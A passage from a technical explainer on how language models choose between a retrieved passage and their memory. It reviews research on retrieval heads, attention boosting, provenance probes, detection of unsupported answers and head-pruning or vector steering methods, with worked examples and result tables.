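| After adding 5 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| After multiplying by 1,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 | 8 |
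| Final attention weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 5 multiplies a title token's weight, relative to tokens outside the title, by $e^5 \approx 148$, but "The" still gets less than 1% of the attention. Multiplying by 1,000 then gives "The" a lead of 2,992 over the first token of the prompt. Because the softmax depends only on differences between scores, the first token's weight falls to about $e^{-2992}$, which a computer rounds to zero, and the head attends only to "The".

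Once the model has written "The", the head computes new scores. Suppose they are −9 for "The" and −1 for "Raven". The two steps turn these into −4,000 and 4,000, so the head attends only to "Raven". The edit confines the head to the title, and the head's own scores select the token within it, so the model copies one token at a time. Adding a huge constant to both tokens' scores would also keep the head inside the title, but it would leave the ratio between their attention weights unchanged, so a head with similar scores for both would send a blend of "The" and "Raven". Multiplying turns even a lead of 0.1 into a lead of 100, so the head attends only to the leading token, as long as that token's score ends up above zero.

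If every title token's score is still below zero after the first step, multiplying by 1,000 drives the head's attention away from the title. The paper's formula multiplies the scores of all title tokens, but its text describes amplifying only those above zero, which would leave such a head roughly where it was. Either way, that head is unlikely to help at that step, and the copying has to come from other heads.

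| Model | Heads edited | Recall of the title, random heads | Recall of the title, retrieval heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 40 | 15.94% | 93.45% |
| Mistral | 40 | 8.56% | 97.03% |
| Gemma | 30 | 3.89% | 87.36% |

Kahardipraja and colleagues also modified attention in random heads, and the comparison shows that forced attention alone doesn't make a head copy. Part of the random heads' score may again be partial credit for common words such as "of". The differences between models mean little, because they chose the smallest number of retrieval heads that gave about 90% recall on a development set. The result does show how few heads it takes, roughly 4% of each model's total.

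This is good evidence that these heads can copy. A head's value and output matrices determine what it passes on from a token, and these heads evidently pass on enough for the model to write that token. But in an ordinary run, the head also has to find the right token through its queries and keys. Here the researchers chose the token and gave it an attention weight of 1 in up to 40 heads at once. The experiment doesn't show that these heads would attend to "firefighter" when someone asks about Tyson's job, or that the model would need them if they did. The evidence for that comes from the relevance scores and from ablation.

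The famous titles are another problem, because after copying "The Road Not", Llama could supply "Taken" from memory. Its published reply also named Robert Frost, whom the biography doesn't mention. The heads may have needed to copy only the start of each title. Random strings of characters, like those Lin and colleagues used for their needles, would rule this out.

### Gentler edits, and training

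Other researchers have increased attention less forcefully, or have trained the model instead. Zhu and colleagues boosted attention to a document they had labelled as relevant, then tried learned vectors called focus directions, which need no label. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of heads to choose the tokens that every head should attend to more. *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) switches off retrieval heads to produce training data.

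| Method | What selects the tokens | What changes | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention boost (Zhu and colleagues) | The researchers' label | 20 contextual heads | Questions with 20 documents | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| Focus directions (Zhu and colleagues) | The heads themselves | 20 contextual heads | Questions with 20 documents | 59.4% | 67.1% |
| DySCO (Ye and colleagues) | QRHeads, at each step | All heads | HotpotQA in 128,000 tokens | 46 | 52 |
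| Preference training (Ma and Okazaki) | The trained model | The model's parameters | HELMET average at 128,000 tokens | 46.40 | 48.68 |

The first two rows use the same model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the same kind of question. Labelling the relevant document gained about 33 points, and doing without the label gained about 8. Most of the benefit of the boost therefore comes from the researchers' knowledge of where the answer is. (The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because some of the other 19 documents also contain a reasonable answer, which the exact-match score counts as wrong.)

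#### Boosting a labelled document

The boost works on the attention weights after the softmax. If a head puts a total weight of $\pi$ on the relevant document, the edit changes the total to

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \pi^{\tau}$$

and rescales all other weights so that they still sum to 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, a head that puts 21% of its attention on the document, as the highest-scoring one did, puts 86% there instead. The weights inside the document keep their proportions, so the head still selects the words.

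With this setting, the model was more accurate than when it received only the relevant document (84.7%). This may be because, even with a single document, the highest-scoring head put only 56% of its attention on it. When Zhu and colleagues used a $\tau$ above 1, which takes attention away from the document, accuracy fell as low as 32.0%, close to the 27.6% reached with no relevant document. This result is more informative about normal use than the poem titles are, because it comes from taking away something the heads do without intervention.

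The choice of heads mattered. Applying a milder boost to fewer than 20 randomly chosen heads raised accuracy by less than 0.3%. Applying the strong boost to 600 of the model's 672 heads lowered accuracy below its starting point.

#### Focus directions

To do without labels, Zhu and colleagues trained two vectors for each head, $\mathbf{d}_Q$ and $\mathbf{d}_K$, to maximise the head's attention to the relevant document. When the model runs, they add both vectors, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the head's queries and keys. Leaving out a constant divisor, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ becomes

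$$(\mathbf{q}_i + \alpha \mathbf{d}_Q) \cdot (\mathbf{k}_j + \alpha \mathbf{d}_K) = \mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j + \alpha\, \mathbf{d}_Q \cdot \mathbf{k}_j + \alpha\, (\mathbf{q}_i + \alpha \mathbf{d}_Q) \cdot \mathbf{d}_K$$

The last term is the same for every token $j$, so the softmax cancels it and, as written, $\mathbf{d}_K$ has no effect. It can have an effect if the code adds it before the rotary position embedding, which would rotate it differently at each position. The middle term gives each token a bonus that depends on its key. In these prompts the documents come before the question, so their keys can't contain information about it, and within that layer a given token gets the same bonus whatever the question is. The bonus can favour document text in general over the first token of the prompt, but only the original term $\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$ can pick out the document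 that answers the question.

This fits what Zhu and colleagues measured. Most of the extra attention to the relevant document came from the attention sink at the first token, and the irrelevant documents also gained a little attention. Accuracy peaked at $\alpha = 0.3$. At $\alpha = 1$, the relevant document got about as much attention as the most distracting irrelevant one, and accuracy dropped to 45.8%, well below the unedited model's score.

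Results on HELMET, a collection of long-context tests, were mixed. Zhu and colleagues tested five models in four settings, using a positive or negative direction in 10 or 20 heads. At least one setting beat the unedited model in 34 of 48 comparisons, but with four tries, one will often beat the baseline by chance. On the retrieval-augmented tasks, all four settings made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct worse at both context lengths in the main results.

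#### Letting some heads guide the rest

DySCO uses QRHeads, the heads that put the most attention on relevant documents while the model processes a question. Ye and colleagues had noticed that these heads keep finding the right place even when the model fails. On an artificial task that requires following a path through a long list of links, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20% as the input grew to 32,000 tokens. At most steps, the QRHeads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%. They just put much less attention on it. For every token to be generated, DySCO therefore does the following:

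1. It runs the model up to the middle layers, averages the attention of the QRHeads over all earlier tokens, and blends the result with the average from previous steps.
2. It keeps the smallest set of tokens that holds 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a limit of 8,192.
3. It runs the whole model with $\log \beta$ added to the scores of these tokens in every head, for some $\beta$ above 1.

Adding $\log \beta$ makes a chosen token's weight $\beta$ times larger relative to the others. The first step of the poem-title edit corresponds to $\beta = 148$. This method has no equivalent of the multiplication that follows that step.

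To check whether the QRHeads matter, Ye and colleagues replaced them with random heads. They also tried choosing the tokens once, at the start, instead of at every step. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens | Path task, 16,000 tokens | Multiple choice, 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 43.4 | 19 | 61 |
| DySCO | 51.2 | 33 | 66 |
| Random heads choose | 47.0 | 20 | 63 |
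| Tokens chosen once | 47.5 | 23 | 64 |

On the path task, nearly all of the gain depends on the QRHeads, but on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, random heads delivered almost half of the gain. Sharpening all attention, without choosing any tokens, raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's HotpotQA score from 46 to 51, one point below DySCO's score. Some of the benefit evidently has little to do with retrieval heads.

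The extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each generated token. Reading a 128,000-token input takes so much computation that the total rises by only 4% to 6%, even with 8,000 tokens of output. With a single retrieved passage and a long answer, the relative increase would be much larger, and attention would be less likely to spread thinly across the input.

#### Training against a model without retrieval heads

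For their method, RetMask, Ma and Okazaki used the copy score to find Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 40 retrieval heads. They had the model answer ordinary chat requests twice, once with these heads switched off and once intact. They then trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, using the intact model's answers as the preferred ones and the others as the rejected ones. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, yet the model improved on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

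RetMask raised the HELMET average from 46.40 to 48.68. Training against a model with 40 non-retrieval heads switched off raised it to 47.19, which suggests that retrieval heads account for roughly two thirds of RetMask's gain. RetMask's largest relative improvements were in writing answers with citations, from 3.09 to 5.25, and in ranking passages by relevance, from 13.73 to 18.16. It gained about one point on retrieval-augmented question answering, where training against the answers of a smaller model gained twice as much. In Qwen3-8B, RetMask raised the average at 128,000 tokens by 0.89, slightly less than training against a model with random heads switched off.

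Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works best when a few heads do most of the copying, because the other heads then can't make up for their loss and the rejected answers are clearly worse. This is a reasonable guess from four models. They also measured copy scores again after training. In Llama, the scores of the heads they had switched off rose by 0.051 on average, and those of all the others by 0.001. Unlike the poem-title edit, this is a change in where the heads attend without help. It doesn't prove that stronger copying improved the HELMET scores, since training changed the rest of the model as well.

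### Reading the source from the heads' outputs

If retrieval heads write the words they copy, their outputs should reveal when an answer comes from the passage. Kahardipraja and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal values. They first apply the logit lens to each retrieval head at the last token of the prompt:

$$\ell^h(t) = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathrm{LN}\big(W_O^h\, \mathbf{z}^h\big)$$

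Apart from the normalisation step $\mathrm{LN}$, this is the head's direct term for token $t$. The probe is a weighted sum of these scores:

$$s(t) = \sum_{h} w_h\, \ell^h(t)$$

The researchers fit the weights $w_h$ so that $s(t)$ is as close as possible to 1 for tokens from the passage and to 0 for tokens from memory. They then choose a threshold between 0 and 1.

Suppose the probe uses two heads, with weights of 0.1 and 0.05. On the Tyson prompt, their scores for "firefighter" are 8 and 4, so $s = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1$. Their scores for "boxer" are 1 and 2, so $s = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. Any threshold between 0.2 and 1 assigns "firefighter" to the passage and "boxer" to memory.

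To find the place in the passage, they combine the heads' attention weights, counting each head by its term in the sum:

$$\hat{A}_j = \sum_{h} w_h\, \ell^h(t)\, A^h_j$$

The predicted source is the token $j$ with the highest total. In the example, suppose head 1 puts 0.6 of its attention on "firefighter" and 0.3 on the first token of the prompt, while head 2 puts 0.1 on "firefighter" and 0.9 on the first token. A plain average would rank the first token higher, at 0.6 to 0.35. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50 for "firefighter" and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 for the first token, so "firefighter" is the predicted source. In the real models, plain averaging gave scores about 10% lower.

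| Model | Passage or memory (ROC AUC) | Location, weighted attention | Location, full relevance pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma | 94% | 84% | 96% |

The ROC AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passage token gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen memory token, so guessing would give 50%. The other columns show how often the method picked the exact position of the planted answer. The relevance pass runs AttnLRP from the answer back to the input. It is more accurate than the weighted sum, especially in Gemma, but needs an extra backward pass, while the weighted sum uses attention weights the model has already computed.

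### What the probe detects

Whether these results solve source tracking depends a lot on how the training examples got their labels. All the examples come from NQ-Swap prompts with counterfactual passages. Kahardipraja and colleagues kept only the cases where the passage's answer and the remembered answer were both among the ten most likely next tokens, which they say lets them compare the two kinds of retrieval "for identical inputs".

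Each example consists of the head outputs, a target token and a label that goes with the target. Taken together with the phrase "identical inputs", this suggests that one prompt supplies two examples. On the Tyson prompt, they would be "firefighter" with the label 1 and "boxer" with the label 0, both with exactly the same head outputs. Only the target token's vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ would differ. The paper doesn't describe the pairing outright, but its demonstration also fits. For the question "Where does llama originate from?", the probe assigns "Meta" to the document and both "South America" and "Africa" to memory. A model would begin its answer with just one of these. (Llamas don't come from Africa, so "memory" here can only mean "not from the document".)

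If this reading is right, the labels don't depend on what the model answered. When Llama answers "boxer", "firefighter" still counts as a passage token. The probe then detects which of two candidate words the retrieval heads are promoting. It hasn't been fitted to distinguish runs where the model copies from the passage from runs where it answers from memory, because both labels come from the same run.

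Simply searching the passage for the target word might work as well as the probe. The altered passage contains "firefighter" but not "boxer", so a search would separate most such pairs without any access to the network. It would also find the right location whenever the answer occurs only once. The reported scores should be compared with this baseline. The probe also has an advantage because Kahardipraja and colleagues had selected its heads for their contribution to planted answers on the same dataset.

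The probe still provides some evidence about the heads, because both words were plausible next tokens and the retrieval heads promoted the passage's word far more than the remembered one. Judging by their logit-lens scores, some heads were highly active only occasionally, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that different heads copy different tokens.

The probe would be most useful when the passage is true, because a text search can't then show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. If the passage names Germany and the model would have answered "Germany" anyway, the retrieval heads probably promote the word, and the probe would attribute it to the passage. That could correctly describe what those heads do and still be misleading if memory alone would have been enough.

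Labels from interventions would make a better test. For each answer to a question with a true passage, a researcher could ask the question closed-book, and also replace the answer in the passage and run the model again:

| Closed-book answer | After replacing the answer in the passage | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different | Follows the new passage | Passage |
| Same | Stays the same | Memory |
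| Same | Follows the new passage | Either source is enough, but the passage wins a conflict |

The probe would have to predict these labels from the original run, where the passage always contains the target word. Some passages should also mention the remembered answer in an unrelated role, for example by saying that a neighbour of Tyson's was a boxer. If the probe attributed a remembered "boxer" to the passage, it would be responding to the word's presence rather than its source.

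### Detecting answers that the passage doesn't support

Someone running a retrieval system may care more about whether the passage supports an answer than where the answer came from. Sun and colleagues introduced ReDeEP in 2024 to look for unsupported statements using two internal scores, one for attention heads and one for MLP layers. In *InterpDetect* (2025), Tan, Huang and colleagues rebuilt these scores for the very small model Qwen3-0.6B and trained a classifier on them.

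The external context score is meant to capture how much the model uses the passage. For each sentence $r$ of the answer, it takes the piece of the passage $c^h(r)$ to which head $h$ attends most, and measures how similar the two texts are:

$$\mathrm{ECS}^{h}(r) = \cos\big(e(r),\; e(c^{h}(r))\big)$$

where $e$ turns a text into a vector. The parametric knowledge score is meant to capture how much the MLP layers add from memory. It applies the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after an MLP layer, which gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, and measures the distance between them:

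$$\mathrm{PKS}^{\ell}(n) = \mathrm{JSD}\big(p(\mathbf{x}^{\text{before}}_n),\; p(\mathbf{x}^{\text{after}}_n)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $n$ is the token position, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. A sentence's score is the average over its tokens.

The context score and the parametric score both measure less than their names imply. The context score uses attention only to choose a piece of the passage, then measures how similar that piece is to the generated text. If the passage says "Tyson was a firefighter", the answer "Tyson was a boxer" could get a high score because the sentences are so similar, even though it contradicts the passage. The parametric score rises whenever an MLP layer changes the likely next word, whether the layer is recalling a fact or processing information that heads have just brought over from the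 passage.

Tan and colleagues tested the scores on questions about companies' financial reports. Sentences with unsupported content had lower context scores and, in later layers, higher parametric scores, as ReDeEP would predict. ReDeEP had also found that a head's context score correlated with its tendency to copy in Llama models, but Tan and colleagues found no such correlation in Qwen3-0.6B. They therefore used all 448 heads and 28 MLP layers, then applied a selection step that reduced the 476 scores to 341.

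The detector flags an answer if the classifier flags any of its sentences. On Qwen3-0.6B's own answers, the detector caught 89.84% of the unsupported ones, and 63.89% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 74.68%. Asking Qwen3-0.6B whether the passage supported an answer gave an F1 of 31.52%, so the internal scores contain information that is hard to get by prompting the model. Asking GPT-5 the same question gave 84.40%.

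These percentages mean that the detector caught 115 of 128 unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 65 supported ones. Whether that is good depends on how many supported answers were in the test. If there were fewer than 87, flagging every answer would have given a higher F1 score. The labels are also uncertain because they came from another detector, with at least one of two language models agreeing.

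The other test used answers written by GPT-4.1 mini. Tan and colleagues fed the text of these answers to Qwen3-0.6B and computed the scores from that model. The F1 score was 75.36%, close to GPT-5's 76.92%. The test included 83 unsupported answers and at least 83 supported ones, since TruLens, a commercial detector in the same comparison, wrongly flagged 83 supported answers. Flagging every answer would therefore have given an F1 score of at most 67%.

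An unsupported answer need not come from memory. In an example from the training data, the model was asked for a growth rate, set up the fraction −2161/10327, and answered −20.7%, although the fraction equals −20.9%. The error came from bad arithmetic, not from copying or remembering a number. Conversely, as with K-Precision, an answer can match the passage even if the model ignored it.

The test with GPT-4.1 mini most clearly separates whether the passage supports an answer from whether the answer came from the passage. Qwen3-0.6B didn't generate those answers, so the activity of its heads and MLP layers can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini copied them from the passage or recalled them from memory. That activity can only reflect how well the finished text fits the passage when Qwen3-0.6B processes both.

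## Steering the choice between memory and passage

If some heads favour memory and others favour the passage, changing those heads should change which answer the model gives. Yu and colleagues tested this in Pythia-1.4b by taking a single head that favoured the remembered capital and multiplying its value vectors by −0.7. The model then gave the capital named in the prompt 88% of the time and the remembered one 4% of the time. The negative factor reverses the head's effect instead of just removing it, so a head that had added 3 to the logit of "Warsaw" would now subtract 2.1. The result therefore shows how strongly one head can influence the answer, but not that recall depends on that head. Getting the model to favour memory was harder, and Yu and colleagues warn that the mechanism may not carry over to other tasks.

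A head can also make the remembered answer more likely without retrieving it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 Small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The false answer scored higher than the true one in 96% of cases. The most active heads attended to "Google" whichever answer they supported, and those that supported "Apple" did so mainly by lowering the logit of "Google". This may explain why multiplying a few attention weights strengthened the remembered answer, because a head that suppresses the word it attends to will suppress that word more when its attention increases. Kahardipraja and colleagues' relevance scores would not identify such a head.

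### Where the conflict arises

Jin and colleagues (a different Jin) used knockouts to find out when the two answers start to compete. They gave GPT-2 XL the statement "The capital of France is Rome" and a question about France's capital. In one experiment, they zeroed what attention or MLP layers added at chosen words, about five layers at a time. In another, they stopped the last token from attending to those words, about nine layers at a time. They describe three stages:

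1. **Enriching the words.** Early MLP layers add information to the words in the prompt. Zeroing these layers changed the answer's probability a lot, while zeroing late MLP layers changed it little or not at all.
2. **Passing on the question.** The last token takes in the relation ("capital of") and then the country. Blocking either one at the right depth lowered the answer's probability.
3. **Extracting the answer.** In the middle and late layers, attention brings an answer to the last token. On prompts where the model answered "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, and blocking attention to "France" in the false statement made it less likely.

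On this account, the conflict arises in the third stage, when memory heads and context heads add different answers at the same position. The false statement also slightly strengthens the memorized answer, because it repeats the name from which the model recalls "Paris".

Jin and colleagues then put a true statement before the false one. GPT-2 XL now gave the true answer 97.6% of the time, and attention-blocking tests suggested that it copied "Paris" from the text instead of recalling it. So when a retrieval system supplies several passages and one agrees with memory, the model may no longer use the heads that recalled the answer when the only passage was false.

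### Removing the heads that get in the way

Jin and colleagues' steering method is called PH3, short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing". It scores every head by path patching, then zeroes the outputs of the heads that most reduce the desired answer's lead. It removes heads that reduce the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" to favour the passage, or heads that reduce the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" to favour memory. Jin and colleagues used 200 development examples to choose how many heads to remove, and removing 5% usually worked well.

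They compared PH3 with a plain instruction to use one source and ignore the other, and with context-aware decoding (CAD). CAD runs the model with and without the passage and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose "firefighter" has a logit of 6 with the passage and 1 without it, while "boxer" has 7 with it and 8 without it. With $\alpha = 1$, "firefighter" gets 2 × 6 − 1 = 11 and "boxer" gets 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, so the passage's answer, "firefighter", scores higher.

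The table gives average results, in percent, for eight models on the capital-city prompts. The baseline averages come from the paper's results for individual models.

| Method | Memory use when steering to memory | Passage use when steering to the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Instruction | 20.8 | 85.3 |
| CAD | – | 77.7 |
| Pruning by gradient score | 72.1 | 55.5 |
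| PH3 | 93.7 | 88.8 |
| PH3 with instruction | – | 98.4 |

PH3's main advantage is in steering towards memory. Telling the models to ignore the context made them use it more, probably because they are base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. For steering towards the passage, an instruction was only 3.5 points behind PH3 on average and did better in three of the eight models.

Jin and colleagues scored the heads only on capitals, then tested the same heads on other relations. Average memory use rose from 27% to 71% for official languages, from 37% to 55% for the countries that cities belong to, and from 28% to 55% for continents. The heads therefore also work for other relations, but less effectively than for capitals.

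The test closest to ordinary retrieval used 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. The paper reports an average recall gain of 6.2 points, which matches the results for PH3 combined with an instruction, averaged over three models. PH3 alone gained 4.8 points and the instruction alone gained 2.4, while CAD lost 0.7. The PH3 gains came from pruning 3% of the heads. Pruning 5%, the usual setting for capitals, gained only 2.6 points, so a setting tuned on artificial conflicts can be too strong for ordinary questions.

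### When a head changes sides

PH3 assumes that a head which opposes the passage on one prompt will oppose it on others. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with six sets of facts, the collection that *Memory vs. Context?* calls ParaConflict. Each fact appears in three kinds of prompt:

- **No conflict.** "Lebron James plays the sport of"
- **Sentence conflict.** The same words follow the statement that he plays tennis.
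- **Paragraph conflict.** A fluent paragraph praises his career in tennis before the question.

Li and colleagues took the four heads in Gemma (about 2 billion parameters) whose removal most helped the passage's answer in sentence conflicts about capitals, and removed the same heads in paragraph conflicts. The table gives the change in each answer's probability, in percentage points, for sentence conflicts and then for paragraph conflicts.

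| Head (layer, number) | Passage's answer (sentence / paragraph) | Remembered answer (sentence / paragraph) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 0 | +18 / +4 | −3 / −3 |
| 15, 6 | +16 / +8 | −4 / −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 / −17 | −8 / +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 / −13 | −3 / +7 |

All four heads behave like memory heads when the false claim is a sentence, but heads 9,3 and 13,5 behave like context heads when it is a paragraph. About half of the probability lost by the passage's answer went to the remembered answer, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

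Li and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they removed whole attention or MLP layers. Nearly every removal lowered the remembered answer's probability when there was no conflict, and nearly every one raised it in paragraph conflicts. This is weaker evidence because the probability had little room to rise without a conflict, where they had kept only facts that Gemma recalled correctly, and little room to fall in paragraph conflicts, where it was about 0.03.

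*Memory vs. Context?* describes the reversal as following a slight change in the degree of conflict, but the prompts differ substantially. The paragraph is longer, names the false answer several times and ends with a question-and-answer format. Any of these differences could have caused the reversal, and repetition and wording are both known to affect models' answers.

The experiment also can't show whether the head itself changed. When Li and colleagues remove a head in layer 9, the outputs of later heads change too. Head 9,3 could add the same vector to the residual stream in both conflicts while later heads use it differently. Measuring each head's direct term for the two answers on both kinds of prompt would help to distinguish this from a change in the head itself.

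### Why removals do not add up

When a paragraph contradicted the model's memory, removing one well-chosen head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three heads raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though removing any one of them alone had increased it.

Li and colleagues explain this with a toy network that has two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. It has to recall facts about subjects and also copy whatever token followed an earlier trigger word. They prove that the head in layer 2 can do both jobs. When a prompt calls for both, this head attends to the copyable token in proportion to $e^{C_1}$ and to the subject in proportion to $e^{C_2}$. It supports the copied answer with strength $C_3$ and the remembered answer with strength $C_4$. The remembered answer wins if

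$$e^{C_2} C_4 > e^{C_1} C_3$$

With $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 3$, memory outweighs copying by 8.2 to 7.4. If the copyable token becomes slightly easier to find, so that $C_1 = 2.2$, copying outweighs memory by 9.0 to 8.2. The head can therefore switch from memory to copying while still storing the fact. Li and colleagues call this mixture of jobs in one head "superposition".

The toy network also shows why the effect of removing one head can depend on whether another is removed. The layer-1 head marks the token that follows the trigger, and the layer-2 head needs that mark to find the token to copy. Without the layer-1 head, the layer-2 head stops copying and recalls the fact. But when copying dominates, testing each head separately would classify both as context heads. A researcher who removes both to promote memory therefore also removes the head that would have recalled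 the fact.

This is an existence proof under strong simplifications. The analysis of how training produces such a head assumes that the first layer is already perfect and that all token vectors are exactly orthogonal. The proof makes the reversal in Gemma easier to understand, but doesn't show that heads 9,3 and 13,5 work this way.

### Running the model twice

Their steering method, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), addresses both problems. To select heads, Li and colleagues make each head's output stronger or weaker on a set of only four examples. They keep the heads for which the change helps in every kind of prompt, then take the top 5 or 10, depending on the model. To answer a question, JuICE does the following:

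1. It runs the model normally and saves the outputs of the selected heads.
2. It runs the model again and adds a multiple of each saved output:

$$\mathbf{z}^h \leftarrow \mathbf{z}^h + \beta\,\mathbf{z}^h_{\text{first run}}$$

The factor $\beta$ is positive for heads that JuICE strengthens and negative for heads it counteracts. In the toy network, subtracting the layer-1 head's saved output makes the layer-2 head recall the fact in the second run. JuICE then subtracts the layer-2 head's saved output, which in the first run was mostly the copied answer, so the fact remains.

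The next table shows how often three models gave the true, remembered answer, averaged over the six sets of facts. Each cell gives the percentages for no conflict, sentence conflicts and paragraph conflicts, in that order. JuNE ("Just Run Once") uses the same selection procedure as JuICE but scales the heads in a single run.

| Method | Gemma | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 78.1 / 11.3 / 0.2 | 82.5 / 25.9 / 0.2 | 78.7 / 11.0 / 0.4 |
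| Instruction | 78.1 / 29.6 / 10.5 | 82.5 / 55.0 / 19.8 | 78.7 / 70.1 / 3.7 |
| PH3 | 61.2 / 41.1 / 42.4 | 80.6 / 82.0 / 54.5 | 80.7 / 78.1 / 39.2 |
| JuNE | 76.7 / 59.4 / 52.7 | 80.2 / 74.4 / 71.1 | 80.2 / 77.4 / 73.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 / 75.3 / 73.4 | 82.2 / 82.5 / 83.0 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 84.7 |

In the Llama models, PH3 comes within about six points of JuICE on sentence conflicts but falls far behind on paragraph conflicts. JuNE closes most of that gap in Llama 3, so choosing and scaling heads that work on every kind of prompt matters more there than JuICE's second run. In Gemma, the second run contributes more. Rewording the prompts lowers JuICE's accuracy on both kinds of conflict, to about 71% in Llama 3, but the unsteered model stays below 2%.

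JuICE is less convincing for steering towards the passage. On NQ-Swap, the dataset closest to retrieval-augmented generation, CAD beat it in three of six models and had a higher average, about 40% compared with 36%. In Llama 3, JuICE had the best average over five datasets, largely because it raised accuracy from 24.5% to 75.4% on one that asks for an unusual ending to a proverb. Li and colleagues had used that same task to select the heads.

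### Do the head types survive?

The reversal refutes the strongest claim about head types, that each head serves one source on every prompt, but not the weaker claim that heads lean towards one source on a certain kind of prompt. PH3's results on sentence conflicts support the weaker claim. So do JuICE's results, because the method could not work across all three conditions if no head had a reasonably consistent effect. Li and colleagues selected their heads using questions about capitals and could still steer answers about athletes and authors.

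The head-level evidence covers only four heads in one small model, on questions about capitals, so it is also unclear how common reversals are. Ranking all of a model's heads separately on sentences, paragraphs and real retrieved passages would show how many keep their rank. Kahardipraja and colleagues identified their parametric and in-context heads using natural passages, so those labels are a better guide to retrieval than labels from one-line statements, but a different passage style could still change some labels.

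### Steering without choosing heads

Other researchers change the residual stream directly. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, fine-tuned a model to answer either from the context or from prior knowledge. They then found a single direction in one layer that carries this choice. If $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, an intervention can set the residual stream's component along it to a chosen value $c$:

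$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + (c - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}$$

Changing the component along $\mathbf{w}$ leaves everything at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$ the same. If that component is −2 when the model is meant to use memory and 6 when it is meant to use the context, setting it to 6 should make the model answer from the context.

This steering also worked on models without the fine-tuning, and on datasets that involve several reasoning steps or arithmetic. Similar directions were found in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Models that were better at switching sources tended to have a larger gap between the two values. But the direction came from a task with a known intended source, so it may represent which source the model is supposed to use. The same value may not settle an ordinary conflict between passages and memory.

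A model could have both a shared direction and different head types, since earlier heads could write to the direction and later heads could respond to it. Measuring how much each head adds along $\mathbf{w}$ would test this.

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, build a similar vector without fine-tuning. They collected 7,642 facts covering 27 relations and wrote two short contexts for each. For a ridge in Antarctica, the relevant context falsely places it in the Americas, while the irrelevant one says that the Americas are a popular source of heirloom seeds. The arbitration vector is the difference between the average residual streams:

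$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{irrelevant}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{relevant}}, \qquad \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

They compute it separately for each layer, at the subject, the false answer (here "Americas") or the last token. A positive $\alpha$ makes the false claim look less relevant and should favour recall from memory, while a negative $\alpha$ should favour copying from the passage.

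### Why copying is easier to induce

Farahani and colleagues found that $\alpha = -3$ was enough to induce copying from any of the three positions, with little loss of fluency. Restoring recall required $\alpha = 30$, worked only at the false answer's tokens, and sharply raised perplexity.

Their explanation is that copying only requires the model to attend to a word already in the prompt, while recall requires it to stop using that word and also obtain the true answer from the subject. When they applied the vector at the false answer in Gemma2-2B, attention to that word fell in later layers, attention to the subject rose, and the true answer overtook the false one. Steering at the subject or the last token reduced copying but did not restore recall. They suggest that the last token is too late because the model is already relying on the context by then.

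"Easier" here means needing less force, not succeeding more often. With the strengths above, Gemma2-2B's exact match on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, peaked at 66% for recall and 34% for copying, according to the paper's figure caption. (The main text seems to treat the 34% as the unsteered model's recall, so it is uncertain.)

The tenfold difference in $\alpha$ is also rough, because the only strengths tested were 1, 3, 30 and 100, so 3 and 30 are neighbouring settings. The best layers differed too, and both the arbitration vector and the residual stream can vary in length between layers. A fairer comparison would divide the length of the added vector by the length of the residual stream where it is added.

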